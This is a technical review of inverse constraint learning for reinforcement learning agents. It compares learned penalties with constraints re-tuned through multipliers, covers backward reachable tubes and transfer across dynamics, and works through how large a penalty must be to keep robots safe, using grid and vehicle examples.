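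The tests used five simulated bodies from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, all run in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2D, Swimmer and Inverted Pendulum. Most of the rules forbid the body from entering one side of the space. Hugessen and colleagues trained each method for 5 million steps with each of five random seeds, then measured the reward before the first violation (the feasible reward) and the share of runs with a violation. The main comparison was with the benchmark's version of the method by Anwar and colleagues, which trains the agent with a multiplier.

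Across the five tasks, IRL-Base had a lower violation rate than this rival method, and the difference was statistically significant on three of the four summary measures. Its feasible reward was also generally higher, though not always significantly. IRL-Plus had significantly higher feasible reward on all four measures and a significantly lower violation rate on three. The results for individual bodies were less clear. In three of the five tasks, at least one version of the simpler method earned clearly more feasible reward with a similar violation rate. In the other two, the uncertainty ranges overlapped on both measures.

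Most of the improvement from IRL-Base to IRL-Plus came from replacing the ceiling, especially on Walker2D. Using separate networks to predict reward and cost slightly reduced the feasible reward on its own, and resets alone made little difference. Combining the two helped a little, perhaps because the program could then reset only the cost network.

Earlier work had found that methods with a multiplier cope better with flawed demonstrations. To check this, Hugessen and colleagues trained HalfCheetah on sets of demonstrations in which 20, 50 or 80 per cent broke the rule at least once. An older inverse reinforcement learning method earned no feasible reward. IRL-Plus and the method with a multiplier both kept violations near zero, and IRL-Plus earned more feasible reward, but only the difference at 20 per cent was significant. Hugessen and colleagues don't explain how either method could learn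 the rule when 80 per cent of the demonstrations break it. They tested only one body and one rule, so the result may not hold more widely.

The methods in the main comparison also differ in more than the multiplier. IRL-Plus and IRL-Base train the agent with an algorithm called SAC, while the rival uses PPO. Hugessen and colleagues tried to remove this difference by running the rival with SAC, but none of the six combinations of learning rates they tested, for 3 million steps each, worked consistently. They acknowledge that their results vary a lot between runs, and they don't conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is always better. The experiments support the more modest claim that a program can learn to obey a rule well without a multiplier. This approach also needs less tuning, since they adjusted only the cost network's learning rate for each task.

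Papadopoulos and Vouros provide some outside evidence with a method that also trains the agent without a constrained problem. The less a state resembles the demonstrations, the more a negative safety reward replaces the task reward. They gave every method 40 human demonstrations of each of four tasks. In one navigation task, their agent incurred a safety cost of 34, compared with 49 for an agent trained without any rule. Anwar and colleagues' method incurred 63 in one configuration and 43 in another, but the second configuration earned no task reward. In a second navigation task, a probabilistic method related to Anwar's did best, with a cost of 5 compared with 29 for Papadopoulos and Vouros's agent. Again, one side used SAC and the other PPO, so these results don't isolate the effect of the multiplier either.

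### Learning a penalty and using a constraint

An agent can transfer a learned function to a new task in more than one way. Hugessen and colleagues propose using it as a penalty with a multiplier re-tuned for each task, and write that "there is no loss in the transferability of the constraint" compared with the three-level method. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) had already proposed splitting a learned reward into parts for transfer.

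Suppose the agent has learned a penalty of 2.5 at the hole, and in a new task each step loses ten points instead of one. The straight route now scores −40 and the detour −60. If the agent simply adds the old penalty, the straight route scores −42.5 and the agent crosses the hole. If it treats 2.5 as a cost with a budget of zero, the multiplier rises above 8, which brings the total penalty above 20, and the agent takes the detour. An agent that had learned a cost of 1 would need a multiplier above 20 and would end up with the same total penalty, so the scale of the learned cost doesn't affect the result.

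Yue and colleagues tested the learned penalty only as a fixed penalty. They cite an earlier workshop version of the paper by Hugessen and colleagues but don't discuss the proposal to reuse the penalty as a constraint. The table separates how a program learns a rule from how an agent uses it.

| | Used as a fixed penalty | Used as a constraint with a new multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Learned as a penalty | Unsafe in the target tasks of Yue and colleagues | Proposed by Hugessen and colleagues, who did not test it |
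| Learned with a multiplier | Neither group tested it | Safe in the target grids of Yue and colleagues |

Yue and colleagues compared two combinations that differ in both how the rule is learned and how it is used, so we can't tell from their results which of these made the difference. The theorem suggests that how the rule is used matters more, because both ways of learning have the same possible answers up to scale. One of them may still tend to find better answers in practice.

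### Whether the old multiplier is needed

A learned penalty λc can be reused as a hard constraint without the old multiplier λ, because the scale of the cost c makes no difference under a hard constraint. Liu and colleagues doubt that this conversion would save any work, since recovering c from λc requires λ. They are right if the program needs c in its original units, but reusing the rule doesn't require that.

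Under a soft constraint, the program also has to scale the budget. If the true rule limits the expected total of c to ε, the limit for the learned function λc is λε. When a soft constraint makes the expert give up reward, the best policy uses the whole budget, since any slack would let it earn more. The average learned cost of the expert's runs therefore equals λε, provided that the learned function is a multiple of the true cost. The program can measure this average from the demonstrations without finding λ or ε separately.

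For example, in the grid with a budget of 0.5, the expert crosses the hole in half its runs. A penalty of exactly 2 makes both routes score −6, so crossing half the time becomes one of the best policies. The average learned cost is then 1. An agent that treats the penalty as a cost and 1 as its budget may cross in at most half its runs, the same limit as under the true rule.

An agent that used the same function as a penalty could go wrong even on the source task. Because both routes score −6, crossing every time scores the same as crossing half the time. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* proves generally that, in some constrained problems, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could infer has at least one best policy that is unsafe. This can happen because the best policy under a soft constraint may have to choose at random, whereas a problem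 without constraints always has a best policy that involves no randomness.

The same paper proves that a single penalty may be unable to explain the experts' behavior on two tasks, even when the program is given both task rewards. For example, suppose each step in a second version of the grid loses two points. The straight route then scores −8 and the detour −12, so the expert's coin toss is optimal only with a penalty of 4. The first version requires a penalty of 2. Spreading the penalty over other cells doesn't help, because the difference in total penalty between the routes still has to be 2 in one task and 4 in the other. A constraint with a cost of 2 and a budget of 1 works in both, with multipliers of 1 and 2. These results show a limit of fixed penalties, but they are not evidence against learning a penalty and then using it as a constraint.

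The conversion depends on some details of the learned function. IRL-Plus pushes the cost towards zero wherever the expert goes, on the assumption that everything the expert does is safe. This suits a hard constraint, but under a soft one the expert sometimes enters the forbidden state, so the adjustment would tend to erase the cost that the program needs to learn.

Negative costs would also be a problem, because an agent could break the rule and then visit states with negative cost to bring its total back within the budget. Hugessen and colleagues avoid this by keeping the cost positive. But the plots by Yue and colleagues show small bonuses among the learned corrections in two of the four grids, so simply reversing the sign of those corrections wouldn't produce a sound constraint.

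Even with a hard constraint, a neural network rarely gives permitted states a cost of exactly zero. If each permitted step has a cost of 0.01, a safe route of 100 steps has a total cost of 1, and a budget of zero would forbid it. The budget then has to be slightly positive, and one measured on short demonstrations may be too tight for a longer route. A cost function learned with a multiplier has the same problem, so this isn't an argument against learning a penalty.

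The program saves computation while it learns from demonstrations, because it avoids the three-level search, but it still has to solve a constrained problem for each new task. A cost function from the three-level method also requires this step.

### Evidence since the claim

Neither Hugessen and colleagues nor the later work on their method has tested the transfer claim. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* applies the method to Duckietown, a model road system for small robot cars. The cars earn reward for speed, and the program must learn from demonstrations that they should stay in the right-hand lane. A scripted driver with access to the exact positions of the car and lanes provided the demonstrations.

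The Duckietown team compared the learned penalty with three alternatives, training each for 4 million steps with three seeds. Agents with a hand-designed reward, or with a whole reward learned from scratch, mostly stayed in the lane but made little progress. An agent rewarded only for speed drove well but often left the lane. The agent with the learned penalty also drove well, and on the larger track it spent nearly twice as much time in the lane as the speed-only agent. It still spent more time outside the lane than the two agents that made little progress.

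The team then put the best agent from the smaller simulated track into a physical car, which managed a few turns around a real copy of the track. They transferred a finished policy but didn't reuse the learned penalty to train an agent for a new task. The comparison also didn't include a method with a multiplier.

The HalfCheetah test by Yue and colleagues comes closer because its penalty method was IRL-Base, but they again used the learned function as a fixed penalty. IRL-Base normally rescales rewards, which would largely cancel the 10 per cent increase in the target. If that rescaling was still on, observation noise more likely caused the violations.

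A fairly simple direct test would be to remove the bonuses from the penalties that Yue and colleagues learned in the four grids, then use the result as a cost with a new multiplier in the target grids. If the agents were as safe as those with transferred cost functions and earned as much reward, how the rule was used would explain the earlier failures. If they were less safe or earned less, the simpler method would have lost something that doesn't show up in its performance on the source task.

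## The case that a learned constraint is tied to the demonstrator's abilities

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that a program watching a careful expert usually learns a stricter rule than the one the expert follows, whereas both views above assume it learns the same rule. According to the paper, the learned rule also forbids every situation from which that expert could no longer avoid breaking the original one. How much stricter it is depends on the expert's brakes and steering, so it may not fit a machine with better or worse ones.

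Suppose a car drives down a narrow lane towards a tree, with no room to swerve, and the driver's rule is not to hit the tree. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so if it is still going that fast 20 metres from the tree, a collision is unavoidable. A good driver never gets into that position, so the demonstrations contain neither collisions nor approaches that make one unavoidable. An observer can't tell from them whether the driver's rule forbids the collisions or the approaches.

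### Failure sets and tubes

Control engineers distinguish the failure set from the backward reachable tube. The failure set contains the states that already break the rule, such as a car touching a tree. The tube contains those states and every state from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding them. A state includes speed and heading as well as position. For a car at distance x from the tree, with speed v and braking rate a, the tube is every state in which x is less than v²/2a. The tube therefore depends on the car's brakes as well as the tree's position, while the failure set depends only on the tree's position.

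The general definition allows for disturbances such as wind. Let h(s) be a number that is negative inside F and rises with distance from it. The value of a state is then

V(s) = the lowest h on the trajectory from s, if the agent steers as well as it can and the disturbance is as bad as it can be,

and the tube is the set of states where V is negative. This calculation is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. *AnySafe* (2025), which applies it to robots that plan with a learned model of the world, contrasts it with ordinary reinforcement learning. An ordinary agent adds up rewards over time, whereas here only the worst moment counts.

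Qadri and colleagues first prove that, for any given objective, an expert who avoids only F and an expert who avoids the whole tube have the same best policies. A policy that entered the tube would go on to enter F, so every policy that avoids F also avoids the tube. The tube contains F, so every policy that avoids the tube also avoids F. The two experts therefore choose from the same policies.

The proof assumes that failure is certain inside the tube. With wind, some states are in the tube only because the worst possible gust would cause a failure, and an expert who demonstrated on calm days could pass through them safely. The argument works best if the expert drives as though the worst gust might come.

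The same two steps also work for any set that contains F and lies inside the tube. All of these sets fit the demonstrations equally well, so the result so far shows only that the program isn't guaranteed to find F. Which set it finds depends on the algorithm.

### What the program picks

A second theorem shows that an idealised form of inverse constraint learning picks the largest of these sets, the tube. As in the usual loop, the first agent trains without a constraint, but here it also earns a bonus for acting randomly. Because of the bonus, the agent visits every state with at least a small probability. The expert earns the same bonus but obeys the rule. A classifier then learns to tell the agent's states from the expert's, and the best possible classifier gives each state the score

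c(s) = log(ρ(s) / ρᴱ(s)),

where ρ(s) is how often the agent visits the state and ρᴱ(s) is how often the expert does. The expert never enters the tube, so the score there is infinite. Outside the tube both of them visit every state, so the score is finite. If the program forbids the states with infinite scores, it forbids exactly the tube.

The last step requires the expert to visit every safe state. Any safe state the expert misses also gets an infinite score, so the program forbids more than the tube. Qadri and colleagues call their assumptions fairly mild but admit that this one is difficult to guarantee in practice. Demonstrations of several tasks make it easier to meet, because only the combined demonstrations have to cover the safe states.

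The theorem also describes a single, exact round of learning with a classifier that may take any shape. Practical methods run many rounds, and some of them favour small constraints. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one small candidate at a time, so it could stop between the failure set and the tube. Fixing the form of the rule in advance also leaves fewer ways to get it wrong. A method that searches only for a circular obstacle of unknown position can't learn a region that depends on speed.

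### Simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on a Dubins car, a simplified vehicle whose state is its position and heading, which had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1. With no control input, the car rolls forward at a speed of 0.6. An agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. For a clumsy version, both limits were 0.7. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car could reverse at 0.9, faster than any disturbance could push it forward. The clumsy car could reverse at only 0.1, so a disturbance could push it into the obstacle when it faced the obstacle at close range.

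The experts were agents trained with full knowledge of the obstacle, and they demonstrated about 200 combinations of start and goal. Qadri and colleagues ran the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues for five rounds on each car's demonstrations, and separately computed the true tubes with a standard solver. The clumsy car had the larger tube, and each learned constraint looked like the tube of the car it came from. Qadri and colleagues attributed the remaining errors to gaps in the expert demonstrations.

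The evidence that the learned constraint matches the tube is mostly visual. The paper also plots accuracy, precision and recall over three random seeds, but according to the chart's caption, these scores compare the constraint with the true failure set, so they don't measure how close the constraint is to the tube.

Qadri and colleagues say the distinction had gone largely unnoticed because earlier studies often used agile systems. If a machine can stop or turn at once, its tube is hardly bigger than its failure set. In the grid with the hole, an agent in the next cell can always turn aside as long as moves are reliable, so the two sets are identical and no experiment there could distinguish them.

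*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) offers some further support. In its test with an inverted pendulum, the learned constraint marked most of the failure states and also states that lead to failure, though Yang and Sibai also judged this by eye. The paper's simplest robot can stop instantly, so its tube is just the obstacle. The learned constraint identified the obstacle but also forbade the area far from it, where the experts had rarely been.

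They see the tube as useful to learn. A control barrier function gives each state a number B, such that whenever B is at least zero the machine has some action that keeps it there. A safety filter built on B replaces the usual controller's action only when that action would break this condition. Training B requires examples of safe and doomed states, which are hard to label by hand, so Yang and Sibai use the learned constraint to label simulated trajectories. The resulting filters led to collisions in 0 per cent of runs with the simple robot, 0.2 per cent with the pendulum, 1.8 per cent with a Dubins car and 17.1 per cent with a quadrotor. With true labels, the figures were 0, 0.6, 0.3 and 1.5 per cent. Part of the quadrotor's gap came from a shortcut that speeds up training, and without it the collision rate fell to 9.3 per cent.

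The method needs the machine's dynamics, because whether an action keeps B above zero depends on how the machine responds to it. Yang and Sibai tested each filter on the system whose demonstrations produced it, so their results don't show whether a filter transfers to a new machine.

### From one machine to another

A lorry that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, twice as far as the car. Its tube in the lane is every state in which x is less than v²/8. The car's tube is every state in which x is less than v²/16, so it lies inside the lorry's.

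If the car inherits a constraint learned from the lorry, it must keep to speeds from which the lorry could stop. At 25 metres from the tree, it may travel at no more than 14 metres per second, although it could stop in time from 20. The car stays safe but loses time. If its task starts at 20 metres per second with the tree 25 metres away, no policy satisfies the constraint.

Transfer from an agile machine to a clumsy one causes no such trouble. A perfectly agile machine has a tube equal to the failure set, so its constraint amounts to "don't hit the tree". To obey this, a lorry has to stay out of its own tube, which means working out a new policy for its own brakes. If it copied the car's policy, or only checked whether its next state was forbidden, it would brake too late. Sun, He and colleagues (2024) make a related point in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, that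 a policy that satisfied a known constraint in training may easily violate it in a real environment with different dynamics.

A clumsy machine need not become too cautious when it inherits a constraint from a moderately agile one, although Qadri and colleagues conclude that it will. The car's constraint forbids every state with x below v²/16. A lorry that is sure of missing the tree always keeps x at v²/8 or more, so inheriting the car's constraint doesn't restrict it any further.

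The same holds whenever the tubes are nested, as Qadri and colleagues assume. They argue that the states the clumsy machine must avoid under the inherited constraint form a superset of its own tube, which is true only because the two sets are equal. From any state outside its own tube, the machine has a policy that keeps it outside permanently, and so outside the smaller inherited tube as well.

Tubes are nested when one machine can do everything the other can and more. In many real pairs, though, each machine can do something the other can't. One vehicle may brake hard but turn wide, while another turns sharply but has weak brakes. Each can then escape from some situations that the other can't, so a constraint learned from either will forbid some states that the other could handle.

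In theory, the new machine is still safe if it stays out of an inherited tube, whichever agent the tube came from, because every tube contains the failure set. The argument is therefore mainly a warning about lost performance, and it does not undermine the safety guarantee of Yue and colleagues for hard constraints. In practice, though, a learned constraint may be incomplete. The new machine may reach places where the old agent never went during training, and the training data contain no evidence about those places.

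### Separating the rule from the machine

Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set itself by collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. These shared states still include the failure set, but exclude every state from which at least one of the demonstrators could have avoided failure. They leave this for future work.

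The proposal depends on choosing the right demonstrators. If the tubes are nested, their intersection is the smallest one, so adding the lorry's demonstrations to the car's removes no states from it. A second demonstrator helps only if it can escape from situations that the first cannot. A safe state that one expert never visited does no harm if another expert visited it. But if any one constraint misses a dangerous state, the intersection misses it too, even if all the others include it.

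They also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. In the lane, a constraint on position alone can't forbid being 20 metres from the tree at high speed without also forbidding it at walking pace. Since the demonstrations include slow approaches, the program can forbid only the tree itself. Anwar and colleagues trained a constraint of this kind, using only horizontal position. But somebody has to know which features to keep. If the true rule is a speed limit, a constraint on position will miss it.

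Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state, and the failure set to a reward function. A value function makes it easier to find a good policy, because the agent doesn't have to look ahead, but it is only correct for one set of dynamics. Similarly, an agent that knows the tube doesn't have to discover which states make failure unavoidable, so it should learn a safe policy from fewer samples. This makes the tube more useful than the failure set if the machine won't change.

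Robotics engineers often separate a rule from the robot's physical limits. *AnySafe* specifies the failure set separately and uses a model of the dynamics to derive the states from which failure is unavoidable. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) trains one predictive model across many robots but treats stopping distances, joint limits and the steepest passable slope as specific to each body. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, predicts that rules about meaning, such as keeping away from people, will transfer more readily than physical limits. The first two are design choices and the third is an expectation, and in all three cases people state at least part of the rule themselves. Inverse constraint learning is for inferring unwritten rules from demonstrations, which also reflect the demonstrator's physical limits.

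### The angle between two environments

Yue and colleagues find the same difficulty in the mathematics of cost functions. Suppose a car passes the last point at which it could have stopped and hits the tree one step later. With a discount factor of 0.7, a cost of 1 for the collision has the same discounted total as a cost of 0.7 for passing that point, so the two cost functions fit the demonstrations equally well. If the car gets better brakes, only the first is still right, because the second penalizes a state from which the car can now stop in time.

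Changes like this, which don't affect the best policy, are called potential shaping. For any given dynamics, they form a subspace (a flat region, such as a plane) of the space of all cost functions. New dynamics tilt this subspace. Yue and colleagues measure the tilt by the largest principal angle, which extends the angle between two planes to higher dimensions. This angle is zero if the dynamics are the same.

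The angle appears in their theorem bounding how much performance a transferred cost function can lose in the target. The loss is at most a constant times the larger of two terms. The first is the squared error in the learned cost, counting only differences that matter in the target, multiplied by the squared sine of the angle. The second reflects how much the learned cost would lose with the new reward under the old dynamics. The first term is therefore small if either the error or the change in dynamics is small.

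The theorem shows what matters but doesn't give a usable number. The second term of its bound is divided by a constant that shrinks exponentially as rewards grow or the agent acts less randomly. With adjusted rewards of up to 1, a discount factor of 0.7 and a weight of 0.1 on randomness, that constant contains a factor of about 10⁻²⁹, so even a tiny loss under the old dynamics would make the bound enormous. Few real environments would meet the theorem's condition on visiting every permitted state, because it must hold for every policy.

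### How a soft constraint fails

Yue and colleagues return to their two-column grid to show how new dynamics can make a soft constraint fail. The forbidden cell is two moves above the start and has a true cost of 1, so going straight up has a discounted cost of 0.7² = 0.49. This exceeds the budget of 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.392, so the expert goes around the cell.

The program might infer a cost of 0.85 for the cell. The straight route then costs 0.4165, which is still over budget, so the inferred cost explains the expert's choice. In the target, a move up into the forbidden cell succeeds only 90 per cent of the time and otherwise puts the agent in the safe column.

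| | Straight route, inferred cost | Straight route, true cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.417 | 0.490 | 0.392 |
| Target | 0.375 | 0.441 | 0.392 |

The agent with the inferred cost now goes straight up and breaks the true rule. (Yue and colleagues print the exponent of the discount as −2, but the cell is two steps into the future, so it should be 2. The comparisons come out the same either way.)

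The cause is that any inferred cost above 0.8 explains the expert's behavior, but only one above about 0.89 keeps the agent out of the cell in the target task. A learned cost can therefore be too small under a soft constraint, just as a learned penalty can. The example also depends on the expert never choosing at random. The best policy under this budget would go straight up in four runs out of five, which uses the whole budget, and demonstrations of that policy would narrow the inferred cost to exactly 1.

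### Preparing for the wrong dynamics

A program can try to learn a constraint that still works when the dynamics differ slightly, rather than one that suits every machine. Xu and Liu take this approach in *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024). They show that a mismatch between the training and deployment environments can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. To address this, they train the agent against an opposing policy that simulates errors in the dynamics. The program then adjusts the constraint until agents trained this way behave like the expert. The robust constraints performed better in their experiments, in both discrete and continuous environments.

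The opponent resembles the disturbance in the definition of the tube. A stronger opponent leaves fewer states in which the agent can be sure of staying safe, so protecting against larger errors generally requires more caution. According to Yue and colleagues, the method covers a limited range of dynamics, fixed in advance. That would suit a car whose brakes wear down, but it wouldn't let the car make use of better brakes than the demonstrator had.

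Errors in the dynamics can also enter during learning. Zhang and colleagues infer constraints through a learned model of the dynamics and analyse how sensitive the result is to mistakes in that model. If the model overestimates how well a lorry brakes, for example, early braking looks like a wish to keep well away from trees.

### What a penalty suffers

A penalty is just as ambiguous, because it comes from the same demonstrations. The program may attach it to the tree or to the point of no return. Villin and colleagues describe the general problem for learned rewards. Demonstrations in one environment cannot distinguish between rewards whose differences have no effect there, and a learned reward transfers only to dynamics under which those differences still have little effect. Viano, Huang and colleagues, in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, bound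 the resulting loss of performance by the distance between the expert's dynamics and the learner's.

Demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity for rewards. This result is stronger than the one for intersected constraints, but it assumes that the expert acts slightly at random, so that the frequency of each action shows how much the expert values it. A hard ban produces no such gradations because the expert never takes the forbidden action. Villin and colleagues' program learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods.

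A fixed penalty can also become too weak when the dynamics change, even if the reward stays the same. If the floor in the grid with the hole becomes so slick that an agent on the straight route slides past the hole half the time, the expected penalty falls from 2.5 to 1.25. The straight route then scores −5.25 and the detour −6, so the agent takes the straight route. A hard constraint would still rule out that route, because its expected cost of 0.5 is above zero.

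Not every change weakens a penalty in this way. In the example where the soft constraint failed, a fixed penalty would have kept the agent safe. With the penalty of 3 from the earlier version of that grid, going up is worth 1.9 in the source and turning right is worth 2.401. In the target, a failed attempt to go up puts the agent on the safe route, so trying is worth 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 2.401, or about 1.95, and the agent still turns right. The slip made a violation less likely, but it also reduced the gain from the shortcut.

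A penalty also does less harm than a hard constraint when the program has forbidden too much. A car that inherits the lorry's tube as a hard constraint can never enter it, however long the delay. If the tube is a penalty instead, the car can enter when the time saved is worth more than the penalty, and it will be safe as long as its own brakes can stop it. But the car would also weigh the time saved against the penalty for hitting the tree.

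## Whether a larger or re-tuned penalty closes the gap

A large enough penalty would keep the car away from the tree however much time the shortcut saved. How large it has to be depends on what the agent gains by breaking the rule in the new task.

Let J* be the most task reward that any policy can earn without breaking the rule. A policy π that breaks it earns J(π, r) and has an expected discounted cost of J(π, c), where each violation costs 1. With a fixed penalty p, this policy scores J(π, r) − pJ(π, c). The agent prefers the safe policy exactly when

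p > (J(π, r) − J*) / J(π, c).

The penalty therefore has to exceed the extra reward per expected violation for every policy that breaks the rule. In a finite problem, only the deterministic policies need checking, and there are finitely many of them, so some finite penalty always works as long as at least one policy never breaks the rule.

In the two-column grid of Yue and colleagues, the agent decides one cell above the start whether to go up through the forbidden cell or turn right and go around it. From that cell, the two routes have these values before any penalty:

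| | Up | Right | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: goal worth 10, reliable moves | 4.9 | 2.401 | above 2.499 |
| Goal worth 20, reliable moves | 9.8 | 4.802 | above 4.998 |
| Target: goal worth 20, some random moves | 9.8 | 4.046 | above 5.754 |

A penalty of 3 therefore fails in the target, while 6 works in both tasks. The higher goal reward adds 2.499 to the penalty needed, and the random moves add 0.756. The target figures treat the move out of the decision cell as certain, although the agent moves at random there 30 per cent of the time. If a random move is equally likely in all four directions, and the agent stays put when it hits a wall, the penalty needed rises to about 5.87, so a penalty of 6 is still just enough.

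The same rule applies to the small test in which Yue and colleagues raised only the goal reward. Their fixed penalty was safe at a reward of 1.4 and unsafe at 1.6. When the goal is the only source of reward, the penalty needed grows in proportion to it, so the learned penalty must have been between 1.4 and 1.6 times the minimum needed for the source task. Multiplying it by 1.43 would have been enough for a reward of 2, and multiplying it by 5 would have been enough for a reward of 7. The failures in this test therefore happened entirely because the penalty was too small.

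### What sets the size

Setting the penalty in advance requires knowing something about the target task. In the two-column grid with reliable moves, a penalty above 20 is enough for any task that pays at most 20 points, once, for reaching a goal. The agent can gain at most 20 by entering the forbidden cell, and it can always score zero by staying where it is. This argument uses a limit on the target's rewards and the value of one safe policy, even a useless one.

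Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that actions have certain outcomes, that failure ends the run, and that a doomed agent fails within some maximum number of steps, T. A finite penalty then makes every optimal policy safe, and each of these policies is also the best that the constraint allows. Any larger penalty works equally well, because an agent that never fails never pays it. A sufficient size is any penalty above

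[R₁(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R₂ − R₃)/γ − V] / γᵀ.

R₁ is the highest reward for a step in a doomed state, R₂ is the highest reward for an action that leaves the agent doomed, and R₃ is the lowest reward for an action that keeps it safe. V is the best safe policy's return from the worst starting point that is still safe. If the agent can continue after a failure, as in the two-column grid, the penalty must also offset the reward the agent can collect afterwards.

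Dividing by γᵀ can make the required penalty very large. In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a shelf loses a point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains a point per unit of time while it falls, and is penalized when it hits the ground. With the values used in the paper's plots, a fall lasting one unit of time requires a penalty above 4.4, a fall of three units about 39, and a fall of five units about 295, because the robot discounts the impact more the longer it falls. Putting the penalty on the edge of the shelf instead of the ground therefore helps. A rule learned as a backward reachable tube does this automatically, since it also marks the states where failure has become unavoidable.

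Knowing the limit on a task's rewards is not enough to set the penalty. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, under three different task rewards. If the satellite earns a point only for resting at its target position, any penalty above zero keeps it safe when it starts from a state where failure can still be avoided. The penalty has to be about 111 if it earns a point for being near the target at any speed, and about 136 if it loses points for moving fast and for using its thruster. No single step is worth more than two points in any task. A penalty of 1 learned from the first task would fail in the other two, even though the satellite and the safety rule are the same.

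Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that works for every task reward within known limits, and they allow for chance. Their tasks have no discounting and end in either a goal or an unsafe state. The penalty they propose is

(highest reward − lowest reward) × D / C.

D is the longest average time a policy can take to finish. C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is 1 when outcomes are certain and falls towards 0 as they become more random. The formula follows the same logic as the rule above. D limits what the agent can gain by taking a risk, and C is the smallest amount by which a riskier policy raises the chance of failure. The paper also states that any smaller penalty is unsafe whatever the reward, but this can't be right in general, because a tiny penalty is enough if the task gives the agent no reason to break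 the rule.

Very large penalties can hinder training even where the theory allows them. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties of up to 5 points in a grid with lava, where the goal was worth 1 point and a quarter of the moves were random. The larger penalties slowed training. Massiani and colleagues likewise expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best with neural networks, partly because an oversized one can discourage exploration.

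### When no policy is completely safe

Larger penalties are harmless only if the agent can avoid violations altogether. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance when it can't, as in the target version of the two-column grid. In both the decision cell and the cell to its right, the agent moves at random 30 per cent of the time. Every route to the goal passes through one of these two cells, so the agent always risks slipping into the forbidden cell on its way there.

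Under the same assumptions about random moves as before, the ways of applying the rule compare as follows.

| How the agent applies the rule | What it does | Runs that enter the forbidden cell |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 3 | Goes straight up | About 9 in 10 |
| Fixed penalty of 6 | Moves right at once and goes up the right-hand column | About 1 in 130 |
| No moves into the forbidden cell, no charge for slips | Goes up one cell, then turns right | About 1 in 10 |
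| Penalty above about 1,200, or a budget of exactly zero | Never leaves the bottom row | None |

Removing the forbidden moves gives a much higher violation rate than the penalty of 6. An agent that is not penalized for slipping has no reason to avoid the decision cell, and a slip upwards even gets it to the goal sooner. With the penalty, the agent accounts for this risk and takes an equally short route on which it would have to slip twice in a row to enter the forbidden cell. A budget of exactly zero rules out any risk, which here means giving up the task, and an extremely large penalty has the same effect.

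A constraint with a small positive budget would also let the agent do the task safely, but someone has to choose that budget. If an engineer leaves it at zero and trains with a multiplier, every slip raises the multiplier a little. In this grid, the multiplier would take more than a hundred thousand rounds to reach 1,200 at the step size of 0.5 used earlier. Training would normally stop long before that, so the supposedly hard constraint would act as a moderate penalty.

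A learned rule that forbids too much raises a similar problem. Suppose moves are now reliable, but the program has also marked the top-right corner of the grid as forbidden because the expert never went there, and the new task gives 20 points for reaching that corner. An agent with a hard constraint can't complete the task. An agent with a penalty of 6 goes to the corner and keeps 14 points. It also stays out of the cell that really is forbidden, since passing through that cell no longer shortens the route. With a penalty above 20, the agent avoids the corner, as it does with a hard constraint.

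The penalty works here because it is larger than the gain from breaking the true rule (zero in this task) and smaller than the value of entering the wrongly marked corner (20). If breaking the true rule were worth more than entering the corner, no single penalty could prevent the first and still allow the second. A moderate penalty is therefore better than a hard constraint only when the agent gains less from doing what is actually dangerous than from doing what is wrongly marked as dangerous.

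### Re-tuning the penalty

Training with a multiplier in the target task finds the right penalty automatically. This example uses the two-column grid with the target values from the first table, counts cost from the decision cell, and keeps the step size of 0.5. The multiplier starts at zero and after twelve rounds reaches 6, its first value above 5.754, and the agent then turns right. If the multiplier starts at the learned penalty of 3 instead, it reaches 6 after six rounds. The trained agent behaves exactly like one with a fixed penalty of 6.

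The penalised and constrained approaches share the same equation. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a fixed penalty is the Lagrangian method with the multiplier's step size set to zero. Hugessen and colleagues likewise say that the two problems differ only in whether the multiplier is adjusted. The two approaches therefore behave differently only when the task changes.

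Ramirez and colleagues argue that penalty weights rarely transfer between problems, because a weight's effect depends on the scale of the other terms in the objective. A budget transfers more easily because it is the requirement itself, expressed in its own units. They write about deep learning in general, and one of their examples is a neural network that must work without at least half of its parameters. Finding a suitable fixed weight took seven complete training runs, whereas a constrained method can do it in one. They don't object to penalties for soft preferences, such as avoiding a toll road.

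To re-tune the penalty, the program must keep the learned cost separate from the task reward, because otherwise a low score could mean either a violation or poor work. Someone must also set a budget, and the agent must train again in the target task or a simulation of it. During that training, it will break the rule until the multiplier is large enough, which takes twelve rounds in the example above, or six with a head start. A robot that must act on a new task at once can't re-tune, so it needs either a penalty sized in advance or a list of forbidden moves.

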